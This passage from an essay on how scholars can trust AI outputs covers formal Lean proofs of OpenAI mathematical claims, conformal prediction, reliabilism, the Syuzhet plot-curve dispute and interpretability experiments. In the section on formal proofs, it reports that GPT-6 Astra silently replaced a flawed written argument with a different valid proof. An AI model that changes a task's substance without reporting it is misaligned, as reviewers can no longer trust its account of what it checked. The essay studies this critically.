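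Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures don't affect whether any of the theorems is true, but they are essential for judging a claim about the model's ability. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or about 9%. It claimed full solutions for 63% of those, which would be about 6% of all the problems posed. A reader could not learn either rate from the manuscripts alone.

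### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel checks a proof against the statement as written in Lean, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what a mathematician meant. A definition may be too narrow, or a theorem may include a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

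This comparison is central to a dispute over another OpenAI result. On 26 October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematicians' sense. Proving existence is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind unless the proof also establishes further properties. Woit's post is a polemic against OpenAI's publicity, but an expert can test his objection by comparing the prize description with the Lean statement. If he is right, the kernel has correctly accepted a proof of a weaker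 result than the company announced.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², and neither factor is negative in this range. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, but the written proof was still wrong.

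Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to the usual procedure for producing formal proofs. The model uses the written argument as a guide, proposes a formal version, runs it through Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the statement counts as success, even if the model has repaired or replaced the original argument without reporting the change.

They found similar differences in a more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds on a quantity involving pressure, and derive them by different methods.

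These differences affect intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. In that case the theorem would still be correct, but a mathematician reading the paper to learn why the theorem holds could not assume that Lean had checked the written argument.

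Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They show that this is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. However, their result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular theorem. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work in a similar way, with a careful review of each new problem and an automatic check of each submitted solution.

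Reviewers who check a formal statement against the original problem are comparing two texts, so an account of the network that wrote the proof would not help them. Some knowledge of the process can still show them where to look. For example, if they know that the procedure accepts any proof that compiles, they have good reason to check the written version separately.

### A guarantee about how often answers are right

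Most outputs, such as a model's dating of an anonymous poem to the eighteenth century, cannot be checked quickly. But an investigator can still guarantee how often such answers will be right by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s. The method replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate.

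Suppose the model assigns a probability to each of five centuries. The investigator collects 99 poems of known date that played no part in the model's training. For each of these calibration cases, she calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct century. A confident correct answer scores close to 0 and a confident wrong one close to 1. She accepts an error rate of 10%, so she sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as her threshold. In general, with *n* calibration cases and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

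If the 90th score is 0.8, she keeps every century that scores 0.8 or less for a new poem, meaning every century the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 55% to the eighteenth century, 30% to the nineteenth and less than 20% to each of the others, her prediction set contains the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

A set made in this way contains the correct century at least 90% of the time. To see why, suppose she could calculate the new poem's score for its correct century and sort it with the other 99. If the new poem is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, it cannot exceed the threshold, so the set includes the correct century. Tied scores can only make this more likely.

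This argument requires no assumptions about the model, which could be a transformer or a person guessing. A poor model also satisfies the guarantee, but its prediction sets are less informative. If it gave every century a probability of 20% for every poem, all the scores would be 0.8 and every set would contain all five centuries, which would provide no information about any poem's date.

The data must be exchangeable, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. Random draws from a single collection meet this condition. If the investigator calibrates on published poems and then dates verses from private letters, the guarantee no longer applies, and the problem may not show in the prediction sets. The guarantee can also fail if the model memorised the calibration poems during training. Their scores would then be unusually low, so the threshold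 would be too strict for poems the model had never seen.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration cases she might have drawn. If she happens to draw 99 easy poems, her threshold will be too low for the poems that follow. With independent draws and no ties, the long-run rate for a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each subgroup. If 80% of the poems come from the nineteenth century and the sets are right for 95% of those, they could be right for only 70% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. A historian interested in the older poems would be relying on a figure that doesn't describe them. She can calibrate separately for groups she specifies in advance, but needs enough dated poems in each. Either way, the method doesn't explain why the model ranked one century above another.

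### Trust based on reliability

People often trust an instrument because of its record, without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop this idea into an account of when someone is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation. They start from essential epistemic opacity, which means that nobody can access and survey all the steps that would justify a result. If knowledge required surveying those steps, many simulations could never provide knowledge.

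Durán and Formanek adapt process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain that process. Their version, computational reliabilism, gives four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can test the program against its mathematical specification and against measurements, check whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, draw on the successes and failures of earlier simulations, and consult experts.

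Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) develops this into a general account of algorithms, on which a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. The evidence for reliability includes formal methods, performance measures, the competence of experts and the research culture around the algorithm, none of which requires access to its inner workings. Durán considers an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals. He argues that if justification came from transparency, belief in the labels would be justified, whereas on his account the algorithm would count as unreliable and the belief would not be justified. Durán is right that knowing how an algorithm reaches its answers is not the same as having evidence that they are true, though a defender of transparency could reply that close inspection would reveal that the algorithm relied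 on irrelevant features.

His definition, taken literally, fits Lean proofs badly. A model that solves 9% of the problems it receives is not reliable, yet anyone who has checked one of its proofs in Lean is justified in believing the theorem. A reliabilist can avoid this problem by treating the model and Lean's kernel together as the algorithm, since the combination returns only proofs the kernel accepts.

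The main objection to computational reliabilism is that a track record covers only past cases, and nobody can tell which new cases resemble them without knowing what the algorithm relies on. Suppose the program for dating poems has learned to rely on old spelling. It might have an excellent record on original editions and fail on editions of the same poems with modernised spelling. This concern is related to what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

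A reliabilist can reply that a record of correct answers is only part of the evidence. Experts know that editors modernise spelling, so they can run each poem through the program in both its original and modernised spelling and compare the dates. This would expose the problem without anyone looking inside the program. The reply is weaker for flaws that nobody thinks to test for, and it depends on information that outsiders may not have. Durán's evidence includes how people specified, coded and maintained the algorithm, which is information about the process, though not about the algorithm's internal workings. OpenAI has this information about its unreleased model, but a mathematician reading one of the manuscripts that lack a Lean proof has very little of it and must check the argument herself.

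## The case for knowing what a model computes, but not how

Schmidt argues that scholars need to understand the transformation a program performs on its input, but can leave the algorithm to computer scientists. He thinks scholarship requires more than trusting a program because of its record. A scholar who only checks whether the results look right, he argues, treats the program as unknowable even when she is able to understand its assumptions. He compares this use of programs to historians' use of psychoanalysis to study people of the past. The historians learned to use its concepts themselves, rather than asking psychoanalysts for verdicts to test against the historical record.

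His main example is sorting. A concordance lists every word in an author's works alphabetically, with the passages where it occurs. Its users must know what alphabetical order is, because it lets them find a word quickly or, if the word isn't in its place, conclude that the author never used it. They don't need to know whether the computer used quicksort, a common algorithm that picks one item, puts the others before or after it, and then sorts each group the same way.

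If "grace" occurs 50 times, alphabetical order doesn't determine which of the 50 passages comes first, so different algorithms may list them differently. A scholar who assumed that the first passage was the earliest could be misled. She can avoid this by asking for a fuller transformation, such as sorting by word and then by date. Schmidt's rule therefore works when the description of the transformation specifies everything the scholar relies on.

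### How Syuzhet drew a plot

Schmidt applies his distinction to a 2015 dispute about the plots of novels. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut drew stories as curves that rise with good fortune and fall with ill fortune, and he saw no reason why people could not feed such simple shapes into computers. In February 2015 the literary scholar Matthew Jockers responded to this idea by releasing Syuzhet, a software package he had used to study about 50,000 novels. "Syuzhet" is the Russian formalists' term for how a narrative organises its events, as opposed to the events themselves.

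The package splits a novel into sentences and scores each one for how positive it is. Annie Swafford explains in *Problems with the Syuzhet Package*, a March 2015 blog post, that "I'm happy" gets a positive number and "This is terrible" a negative one. Jockers used these scores as a stand-in for fortune. A novel produces thousands of scores that jump up and down, so he had to smooth them. He also needed a way to compare novels of different lengths. Dividing every novel into 100 parts and averaging the scores in each did not work well, because the parts of a long novel contain so many positive and negative words that they nearly cancel out.

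The physicist Aaron Dominguez suggested using the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of numbers as the sum of its average and a set of waves. The slowest wave completes one cycle over the length of the series, the next completes two, and so on. A low-pass filter keeps only the slowest waves, which removes rapid changes. By default, Syuzhet kept only three components. Jockers chose three largely by trial and error, because he wanted simple curves and higher settings produced more complicated ones. He then compared the curves of more than 40,000 novels and sorted them into six common, "perhaps archetypal", plot shapes.

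### Humps that were not in the novel

Swafford objected that the scoring missed features such as negation and sarcasm, and that the smoothed curves did not match the scores. In a passage that Jockers quotes, she points out that in one of his own examples the scores are largely flat at the opening but the curve rises.

Swafford experimented on James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. Syuzhet gave the novel the shape Vonnegut called "man in hole", a fall followed by a recovery, with the lowest point around the sermon on hell. Swafford set all the scores in the last third to zero, and the curve barely changed. Jockers replied that the last third was already close to neutral, with an average of −0.05, so the test had changed very little. When he set the middle third to zero instead, the low point moved to the next darkest part of the novel, as it should. But Swafford had also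 set everything to zero except a few sentences in the middle, and the curve still had a hump on either side of the dip.

Jockers admitted that these humps do not exist in the story, but he still thought the curve was a tolerable approximation, because a character whose life is neutral before a disaster is comparatively well off. Engineers call such humps ringing. A sudden dip is made up of slow and fast waves, and the fast waves cancel out the slow ones on either side of it. A low-pass filter discards the fast waves, which leaves the humps. Suppose a story has eight parts that all score 0 except the fourth, which scores −8. Keeping only the average and the slowest wave gives the fourth part −3 and the eighth part +1, the highest value in the story, although nothing good happens there. Jockers showed that the humps disappeared when he kept 100 components, but at that setting the curve of a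 real novel is hard to interpret.

### Why every plot ended where it began

Schmidt (2015), in *Commodius vici of recirculation*, identified a different problem, which is that a Fourier transform treats a novel as if it ended where it began. Every wave in the transform completes a whole number of cycles over the length of the text, so any sum of these waves ends at the level where it started. A curve made from a few slow waves therefore has to bend back towards its starting level as the novel ends. Schmidt's title comes from Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, one of the few novels that fit this assumption, because its last sentence runs on into its first.

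A steady decline shows the effect. Suppose the eight parts of a tragedy score 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, with an average of 0.5. If there are *N* scores, numbered from 0 to *N* − 1, and *x*ₙ is the score at position *n*, the slowest wave is

*a* cos(2π*n*/*N*) + *b* sin(2π*n*/*N*)

where *a* is 2/*N* times the sum of all the *x*ₙ cos(2π*n*/*N*), and *b* is the same with sines. Here *a* is 1 and *b* is about 2.41. Adding the wave to the average gives the second row of figures below.

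| Part of the story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Average and slowest Fourier wave | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Average and slowest cosine wave | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −2.2 | −2.7 |

The Fourier version has a rise at each end that the tragedy lacks. One more step would return the curve to 1.5, where it started. Syuzhet's default setting also kept a faster wave, which made its curves less crude than this one, but that wave also ends where it starts.

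Schmidt demonstrated the problem with an artificial plot that rose from −5 to 5, which the Fourier filter made wavy. He also tried every State of the Union address since 1960. Loess, a standard method that fits a simple curve to each stretch of neighbouring points, showed some speeches becoming happier or sadder overall. The Fourier filter's curves for those speeches ended almost where they had started.

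Schmidt then chose two novels on which he expected the method to fail, *Madame Bovary* and Horatio Alger's rags-to-riches story *Ragged Dick*. In the filtered curves, Emma Bovary is as well off after her death as before her infidelity, and Alger's hero finishes on a downward slope. Schmidt admits that he had read neither novel. He knew only that one ends in ruin and the other in success, and any plot that ends far from where it began would have the same problem. Predicting this doesn't require reading the package's code either, because it follows from the use of a Fourier filter, which Jockers had announced when he released the package.

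The problem also affected Jockers's main finding. Each of his six common plots ended at the level where it began, which Schmidt attributes to the filter rather than the novels. Nobody had pointed this out in the package's first two months, although Schmidt thinks the package received far more scrutiny in that time than peer review would have given it.

Jockers gave up the filter three days after Schmidt's post. He had run *Madame Bovary* through it himself and found that the curve rose at the end, though he remembered the novel as one that "does not end well for anyone". He described the result as the kind of validation or invalidation he had hoped for when he put the package online. Schmidt thinks this description misses the point, because he already knew which novels would fail, and why, and was not testing them to find out.

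Still, people who tested the filter by examining its outputs had already found signs of problems. Swafford's experiments had revealed the ringing. A few days before Schmidt's post, Underwood (2015) tried some artificial data and acknowledged, in *why its hard for syuzhet to be right or wrong yet*, that the filter could behave unintuitively at the edges and around extreme values. Schmidt explained the problem at the edges and worked out which novels it would affect.

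Jockers later repaired the package, mainly by adding a discrete cosine transform, which in effect joins the series to its own mirror image so that the ends meet without a jump. The last row of the table shows that the example then falls from beginning to end, as it should, and the new curve for *Madame Bovary* fits its tragic plot better. But the cosine transform assumes that the curve levels off at both ends, and it doesn't prevent ringing. In the story with a single score of −8, keeping three cosine components still gives the first and last parts values above zero. Ringing comes from discarding the fast waves, so Schmidt, who said he was relying on an intuitive understanding of the mathematics, was only partly right to trace it to the assumption that plots repeat.

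Schmidt also values transformations for the ideas they can suggest. He redrew the curves on a circular graph, which puts the end of a novel next to its beginning. With ordinary smoothing, *Madame Bovary* spirals inwards and *Ragged Dick* outwards, and the gap between beginning and end becomes the most obvious feature of each plot. He suggests that a repeating curve might suit situation comedies, whose writers often need to return the characters to where they started so that broadcasters can show the episodes in any order.

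### From designed filters to learned models

Syuzhet's filter was designed, not learned. Jockers used a transform that mathematicians had studied for two centuries, and every property that Schmidt relied on follows from its definition. Developers of a learned model specify the training data, the layout of the network and the measure of error that training reduces, but not the transformation that the trained model carries out.

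In *Why Digital Humanists don't need to understand algorithms*, Schmidt (2016) nevertheless extends his distinction to two learned methods, topic modelling and word embedding. Word embedding places words on a map according to the contexts they occur in. Topic modelling, as he describes it, breaks documents into coherent topics based on which words occur together. He thinks beginners can leave the probability theory for later, but should think hard about whether to count a paragraph, a chapter or a whole book as a document. He grants that the distinction is not completely firm, and calls knowledge of the transformation a bare minimum.

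This is sensible advice for beginners, but "transformation" now means something slightly different. A correct sorting program always returns a sorted list, so its purpose and its result are the same. A topic model is meant to return coherent topics, but it may return incoherent ones, or topics that reflect the method more than the documents. Schmidt's suggestion for improving Syuzhet has the same difficulty. He points out that Vonnegut's curves track fortune, whereas Syuzhet's sentiment scores track happiness, and he suggests a classifier that separates good fortune from bad. Its purpose would be right, but a classifier trained on labelled passages might learn to treat any mention of money as good fortune, and nobody could discover this from a description of its purpose.

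In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its input and output, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

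Marr's example is a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. Marr explains why addition is the right operation by considering what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't affect the total, and paying in two batches should cost the same as paying all at once. At the algorithmic level, the register might use decimal or binary numbers. At the implementational level, it might consist of gears or electronic circuits.

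Schmidt's transformation corresponds roughly to Marr's computational level, and his algorithm to the algorithmic level. But Marr thought that a full understanding required all three of his levels. He recommended starting with the computational level because it is easier to work out how a system solves a problem once you know what the problem is. For a language model, the obvious candidate is predicting the next token, which is the problem it is trained to solve.

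### Predicting errors from the training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Embers of autoregression*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and is named after the way these models write, one token at a time. The researchers asked what errors to expect from a system trained to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted, among other things, that it would perform worse when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

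"Embers of Autoregression" tests whether GPT-4's accuracy depends on how probable the correct answer is, using a cipher called rot-13. The cipher moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so "night" becomes "avtug". Anyone who follows the rule can decode an unlikely sentence as easily as a likely one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. It also did better on rot-13, which people often use online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, than on a similar but much rarer cipher that moves each letter two places.

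This strongly supports the approach, because it predicted an odd pattern of errors in a model whose weights the researchers could not examine. The result shows that GPT-4 was not simply applying the rule to each letter, but it does not show what GPT-4 was doing instead. The model might have decoded some letters and guessed the rest from context, or decoded them all unreliably and then settled on a plausible sentence.

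The figures for GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in 2024. Reasoning models receive further training in working through a problem before answering. o1 performed much better than GPT-4, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did worse when the correct answer was improbable, and it wrote more intermediate text in those cases. These tests don't show how much of the effect remains in 2026 models.

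Glaser's *TrochAIc* applied the idea to metre in 2025. It compares the standard English haiku, with lines of five, seven and five syllables, to rot-13, because both are common online. A poem with lines of six, eight and six syllables would be like a cipher that hardly anyone uses. Glaser asserts that language models cannot reliably write such a poem, but he doesn't test this, and the results for o1 give reason to doubt it for reasoning models.

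Glaser does provide figures on stress. He ran a scansion program over more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century iambic pentameter and compared them with blank verse by GPT-4o. Three unstressed syllables in a row appeared in 41% of the human lines, because English has so many small words such as "to", "a" and "in", but in only 5% of GPT-4o's. About 30% of the eighteenth-century lines reversed the usual order of unstressed and stressed syllables somewhere, typically at the start. GPT-4o used this kind of variation less often when Glaser asked for it.

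Next-word prediction alone doesn't explain these results, because a model that predicted eighteenth-century verse well should reproduce its irregularities about as often as the poets did. Either the model learned mostly from more regular verse, or its later training made its poems more regular. Glaser attributes the results to a combination of digitisation, copyright, literary history and the choice of training tasks. Later training is a plausible cause here too, because Heuser found that instruction training greatly increased one model's use of rhyme.

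Glaser also trained a version of Google's Gemini on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from *Paradise Lost*. After this training, the model varied where the pause fell within the line, as Milton did. Without it, the same model kept pausing after the fourth syllable when told to imitate Milton. The comparison is small, but it suggests that training text affects metre. To predict what a model will do, an investigator may therefore need to know what it was trained on and how its developers adjusted it afterwards, as well as its basic task. This is knowledge of how the model was made, though not of its internal mechanism, and companies often keep it private.

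### Comparing models with each other

In *The Differential Meaning of Models*, Stine and Deitrick (2025) propose describing a model by how its results differ from those of other models, without any theory of its internal workings. Their method applies to models that represent symbols, such as words or documents, as numbers. They assume that the meaning of a word in such a model is its pattern of distances from other words, an idea they take from structuralism.

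Their central definition is the structural map. For a set of symbols *S*, a representation *R* and a measure of distance *d*, it returns the distance between every pair of symbols:

*f*(*S* | *R*, *d*) = { *d*(*R*[*s*ᵢ], *R*[*s*ⱼ]) : *s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ ∈ *S*, *i* ≠ *j* }

Here *R*[*s*ᵢ] stands for the numbers that represent the symbol *s*ᵢ. The structural map discards these numbers and keeps only the distances, so researchers can use it to compare models that represent the same words in quite different ways.

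Take the words "ship", "storm" and "prayer", and three imaginary models that place each word at a point on a plane. Model A puts them at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), model B at (10, 10), (10, 13) and (6, 13), and model C at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 3). If *d* is the ordinary straight-line distance, the structural map gives these results:

| Pair of words | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
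| ship, storm | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| storm, prayer | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| ship, prayer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No word has the same position in A and B, but the structures are identical, so a study of how these words relate could use either model. "Storm" is closer to "ship" in A and B, but closer to "prayer" in C. A simple way to measure the gap between two models is to add up the differences in each row, which gives 0 for A and B and 2 for A and C. Suppose A learned which words occur in the same sentence, C learned which occur in the same chapter, and they are otherwise alike. A researcher could then attribute the gap to the choice of sentence or chapter without knowing how either model calculated its positions.

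Stine and Deitrick tried the method on topic models of 24,378 album reviews from the music magazine *Pitchfork*. They trained 90 models, ten for each of nine numbers of topics between 5 and 1,000. The ten models in each group differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For each model, they calculated the distances between 1,000 of the reviews. They then compared the resulting structures using the Procrustes distance, which is 0 when two structures have the same shape.

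Changing only the random numbers produced average differences between 0.25, for models with 200 topics, and 0.33, for models with five. Comparisons with randomly generated structures gave averages between 0.92 and 1. The models in each group therefore had much in common but were not identical. Schmidt's description of topic modelling fits all 90 models equally well, so nobody could have used it to predict where they would differ. Like the order of the passages under "grace", these differences depend on details that the description of the transformation omits.

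The method can also show that a choice matters less than it seems. Models with 100 topics differed from models with 200 by 0.27 on average, while models with the same number of topics differed from each other by 0.26 and 0.25. For these reviews, doubling the number of topics changed the structure hardly more than retraining with new random numbers.

A topic model outputs its representation of each document, but a large language model's representations are normally intermediate values. A researcher can compare these without explaining how the model produced them, but she needs access to them. If a company gives access only to a chatbot, she would have to ask it to rate how similar words are, and its ratings might not match the distances between the words' representations inside the model.

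### Whether comparison can show which model is right

The table of distances doesn't show whether "storm" belongs closer to "ship" or to "prayer", and Stine and Deitrick don't claim that comparison can settle such questions. In their view, even a benchmark describes an interpretation only relative to the benchmark's own purpose. Their companion paper, *Semiotic Complexity and Its Epistemological Implications for Modeling Culture*, gives the example of a program that classifies texts as religious or not. Suppose the people who label its training data count prayers to a god as religious, but not a sports fan's rituals before a match. The program may score very well and still follow only one of several theories of religion. Stine and Deitrick therefore recommend using several models that are each coherent but inconsistent with one another, rather than looking for a single best one.

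This is persuasive for religion, because scholars disagree about what religion is, but less so for Syuzhet. When Schmidt and Jockers plotted *Madame Bovary* with several smoothing methods, the comparison showed only that the curves differed at the ending. They could tell which curve was wrong because they knew how the novel ends. Agreement between methods would not have proved much either, since Fourier filters with two, three and four components all bend the ending back towards the beginning.

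A comparison can identify an error if the researcher already knows part of the answer, as Schmidt did with his line from −5 to 5. This also works for some learned models. For example, a researcher could replace every second "storm" in the texts with an invented word before training a word-embedding model. The two words would then occur in much the same contexts, so a model that placed them far apart would be wrong. A model that passed this test could still be wrong about how close "storm" is to "prayer".

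## The case for examining the process itself

A scholar who plants an invented word in the training texts can discover that a word-embedding model has gone wrong, but not what inside the model caused the error. She may not need to know the cause if she can switch to a better model. A claim about the model itself, such as that it reasons in a particular way or will fail on a particular kind of question, requires more explanation. Media theorists, digital humanists and interpretability researchers have argued that outputs alone are poor evidence for such claims, though they disagree about what else to study.

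### One answer from a system that gives many

In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) criticise scholars in their own field who type a question into a chatbot, get a foolish answer and present it as proof of what is wrong with generative AI. Offert and Dhaliwal call this "humanities red teaming", after the practice of hiring people to attack a system so that its owner can fix its weaknesses. They object that a single example cannot discredit a system that works by probabilities. Even Alan Turing stated his prediction as a probability when he proposed the imitation game in 1950, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes.

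Arguments from single failures also go out of date. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, and many critics cited this as evidence of what the models lacked. Offert and Dhaliwal point out that developers have since fixed the problem, which undermines the critiques built on it.

However, one example is enough to settle some claims. If a company says its chatbot never reveals private addresses, a single revealed address proves it wrong. The objection applies to claims about what a model usually does, and the remedy for those is to collect more outputs, as Bajohr suggested, so the objection is not a reason to look inside the model.

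Offert and Dhaliwal argue that critics who regard AI systems as black boxes assume they need to study only the inputs and outputs, not the process between them, and so arrive at folk theories. The term comes from Willett Kempton's 1986 study of how people control their heating. Many people believe that setting a thermostat higher warms a house faster, as if it were a valve. An ordinary thermostat only keeps the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature, but people keep the valve theory because it seems to work in daily life.

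They also deny that AI systems are as mysterious as the term suggests. A commercial product usually combines several models and other software, and each part builds on earlier work. Companies also change their products and try different versions on different users, so two people who type the same prompt may be using different systems. A critic who knows none of this may blame the model for something another part of the product did.

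Yet outputs can sometimes expose these other parts. *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks* (Dobson, 2023) describes how Offert and Thao Phan gave the image generator DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "A sign that spells". The images showed that OpenAI was adding words to users' prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. Offert and Phan learned this without access to OpenAI's software, but they needed some knowledge of how such products work, namely that a company might alter a prompt before the model receives it.

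Offert and Dhaliwal do not conclude that humanists should take up internal analysis. They call some methods in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain models' decisions, "spurious and quasi-scientific", and suspect that the field depends on models seeming mysterious. They want critics to think in probabilities, learn more from technical disciplines and read AI systems as closely as they read literary texts, which also depend on many things outside themselves. They only sketch this programme, so it is hard to tell whether it would reveal more than a well-designed series of prompts.

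### What a high score can hide

An example in *Interpretable Outputs* (2021), also by James Dobson, shows how a model can get good results for a bad reason. Dobson trained a classifier to sort short texts from early English books into ballads, prayers and songs, and it labelled 92.3% of 2,000 test texts correctly. The classifier gives every word a weight for each category. When Dobson looked up the largest weights for ballads, "pdf" came first, ahead of "page" and "ballad".

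The word "pdf" came from comments in the digitised files, such as "PDF PAGE 1", which had got into the texts by mistake during preparation. Most of its 382 appearances in the training texts were in ballads. Nobody could have found the error from the test score, because the test texts came from the same files. The classifier also found only 41% of the ballads, but this had little effect on the overall score because ballads made up just 116 of the 2,000 texts. Separate scores for each category would have revealed that weakness, but not the reliance on "pdf".

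A critic of internal analysis could reply that Dobson had other ways to find the mistake. He could have deleted the word from every text and rerun the classifier, or tried it on ballads from a different archive. But he would first have needed a reason to suspect a problem with the files, and the list of weights gave him one. Reliabilists face the same difficulty with modernised spelling.

*Interpretable Outputs* therefore recommends that humanists choose models they can inspect, and treat this as no less important than accuracy. But reading the weights doesn't necessarily explain what separates ballads from songs. Another type of classifier scored 94% on the same texts while relying mainly on different words, which is a small case of underdetermination.

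Transformers have no comparable list of weights with a word beside each one, but Dobson describes other ways a humanist can study them. Some, such as reading the training data or trying borderline cases, require no access to the model's internals. Others require that access, such as comparing the numbers that represent a word in different contexts and at different layers, or disabling part of the network to see what it can no longer do. A researcher can also train a simpler classifier to reproduce the network's labels and read that classifier's weights, but Dobson concedes that this does not explain the network itself.

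He takes seriously the objection that demanding to open every black box draws attention away from social and political questions. But he answers that critics who declare neural networks beyond human understanding leave exaggerated claims about them unchallenged. He also warns against looking only for causes. He separates explanation, an account of how a decision came about, from interpretation, which considers what its ambiguities might mean. In the ballad example, the weights explain why the classifier chose a label, but someone who knows the period must judge whether "tune" and "popery", which also had large weights, reveal anything about ballads.

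### Changing a model from the inside

Another argument for internal analysis is that interpretability researchers can test an account of a mechanism by altering the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

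They began by tracing which features contributed to the answer, and found groups of features for Dallas, Texas, naming a capital and the word "Austin". This trace came from their approximation of the model, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

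Next, the researchers ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the original sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce this result, so the state must play a part in the answer. The trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which suggests the model used both routes at once.

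Changing the prompt could not have settled whether the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps or has memorised it. A model that identifies the state and then recalls its capital would answer "Sacramento" for Oakland, but so would a model that had memorised the capital that goes with each city. An outside tester could tell the model that an invented town lies in Texas and ask for the capital of the state containing it. A correct answer would show that the model can combine two facts, because it cannot have memorised anything about the town, but it would not show that the model does so for Dallas.

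Knowing a mechanism may also let researchers predict what the model will do with new inputs. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and noticed that it was also active in some academic citations. In one, the model had to predict the year the journal *Polymer* published volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. If the feature does the same job here as in ordinary sums, replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 should change the last digit from 5 to 8. The researchers made the replacement, and the model predicted 1998.

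Knowing how a model works can also help find rare failures. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* worked out how a small model trained only to add produces its answers, and used this to identify and explain an unusual kind of sum that it gets wrong. In these sums, a carry has to pass through several columns whose digits add up to 9, as in 44445 + 55555. With random digits, a carry runs from the units through all four other columns about once in 22,000 sums, so random testing could easily miss the problem. A tester who knows arithmetic might try long carries anyway, since they also cause trouble for children, but it is harder to choose test cases when nobody knows in advance what makes a task difficult.

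McCoy and colleagues' work on ciphers shows that researchers can also predict errors without knowing the mechanism, and current methods often fail to find it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. The method doesn't explain why the model attends to some words and not others. Some of their interventions required activating features far more strongly than usual, which may push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Some effects on other features follow automatically from how the researchers intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

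### What models write about their own reasoning

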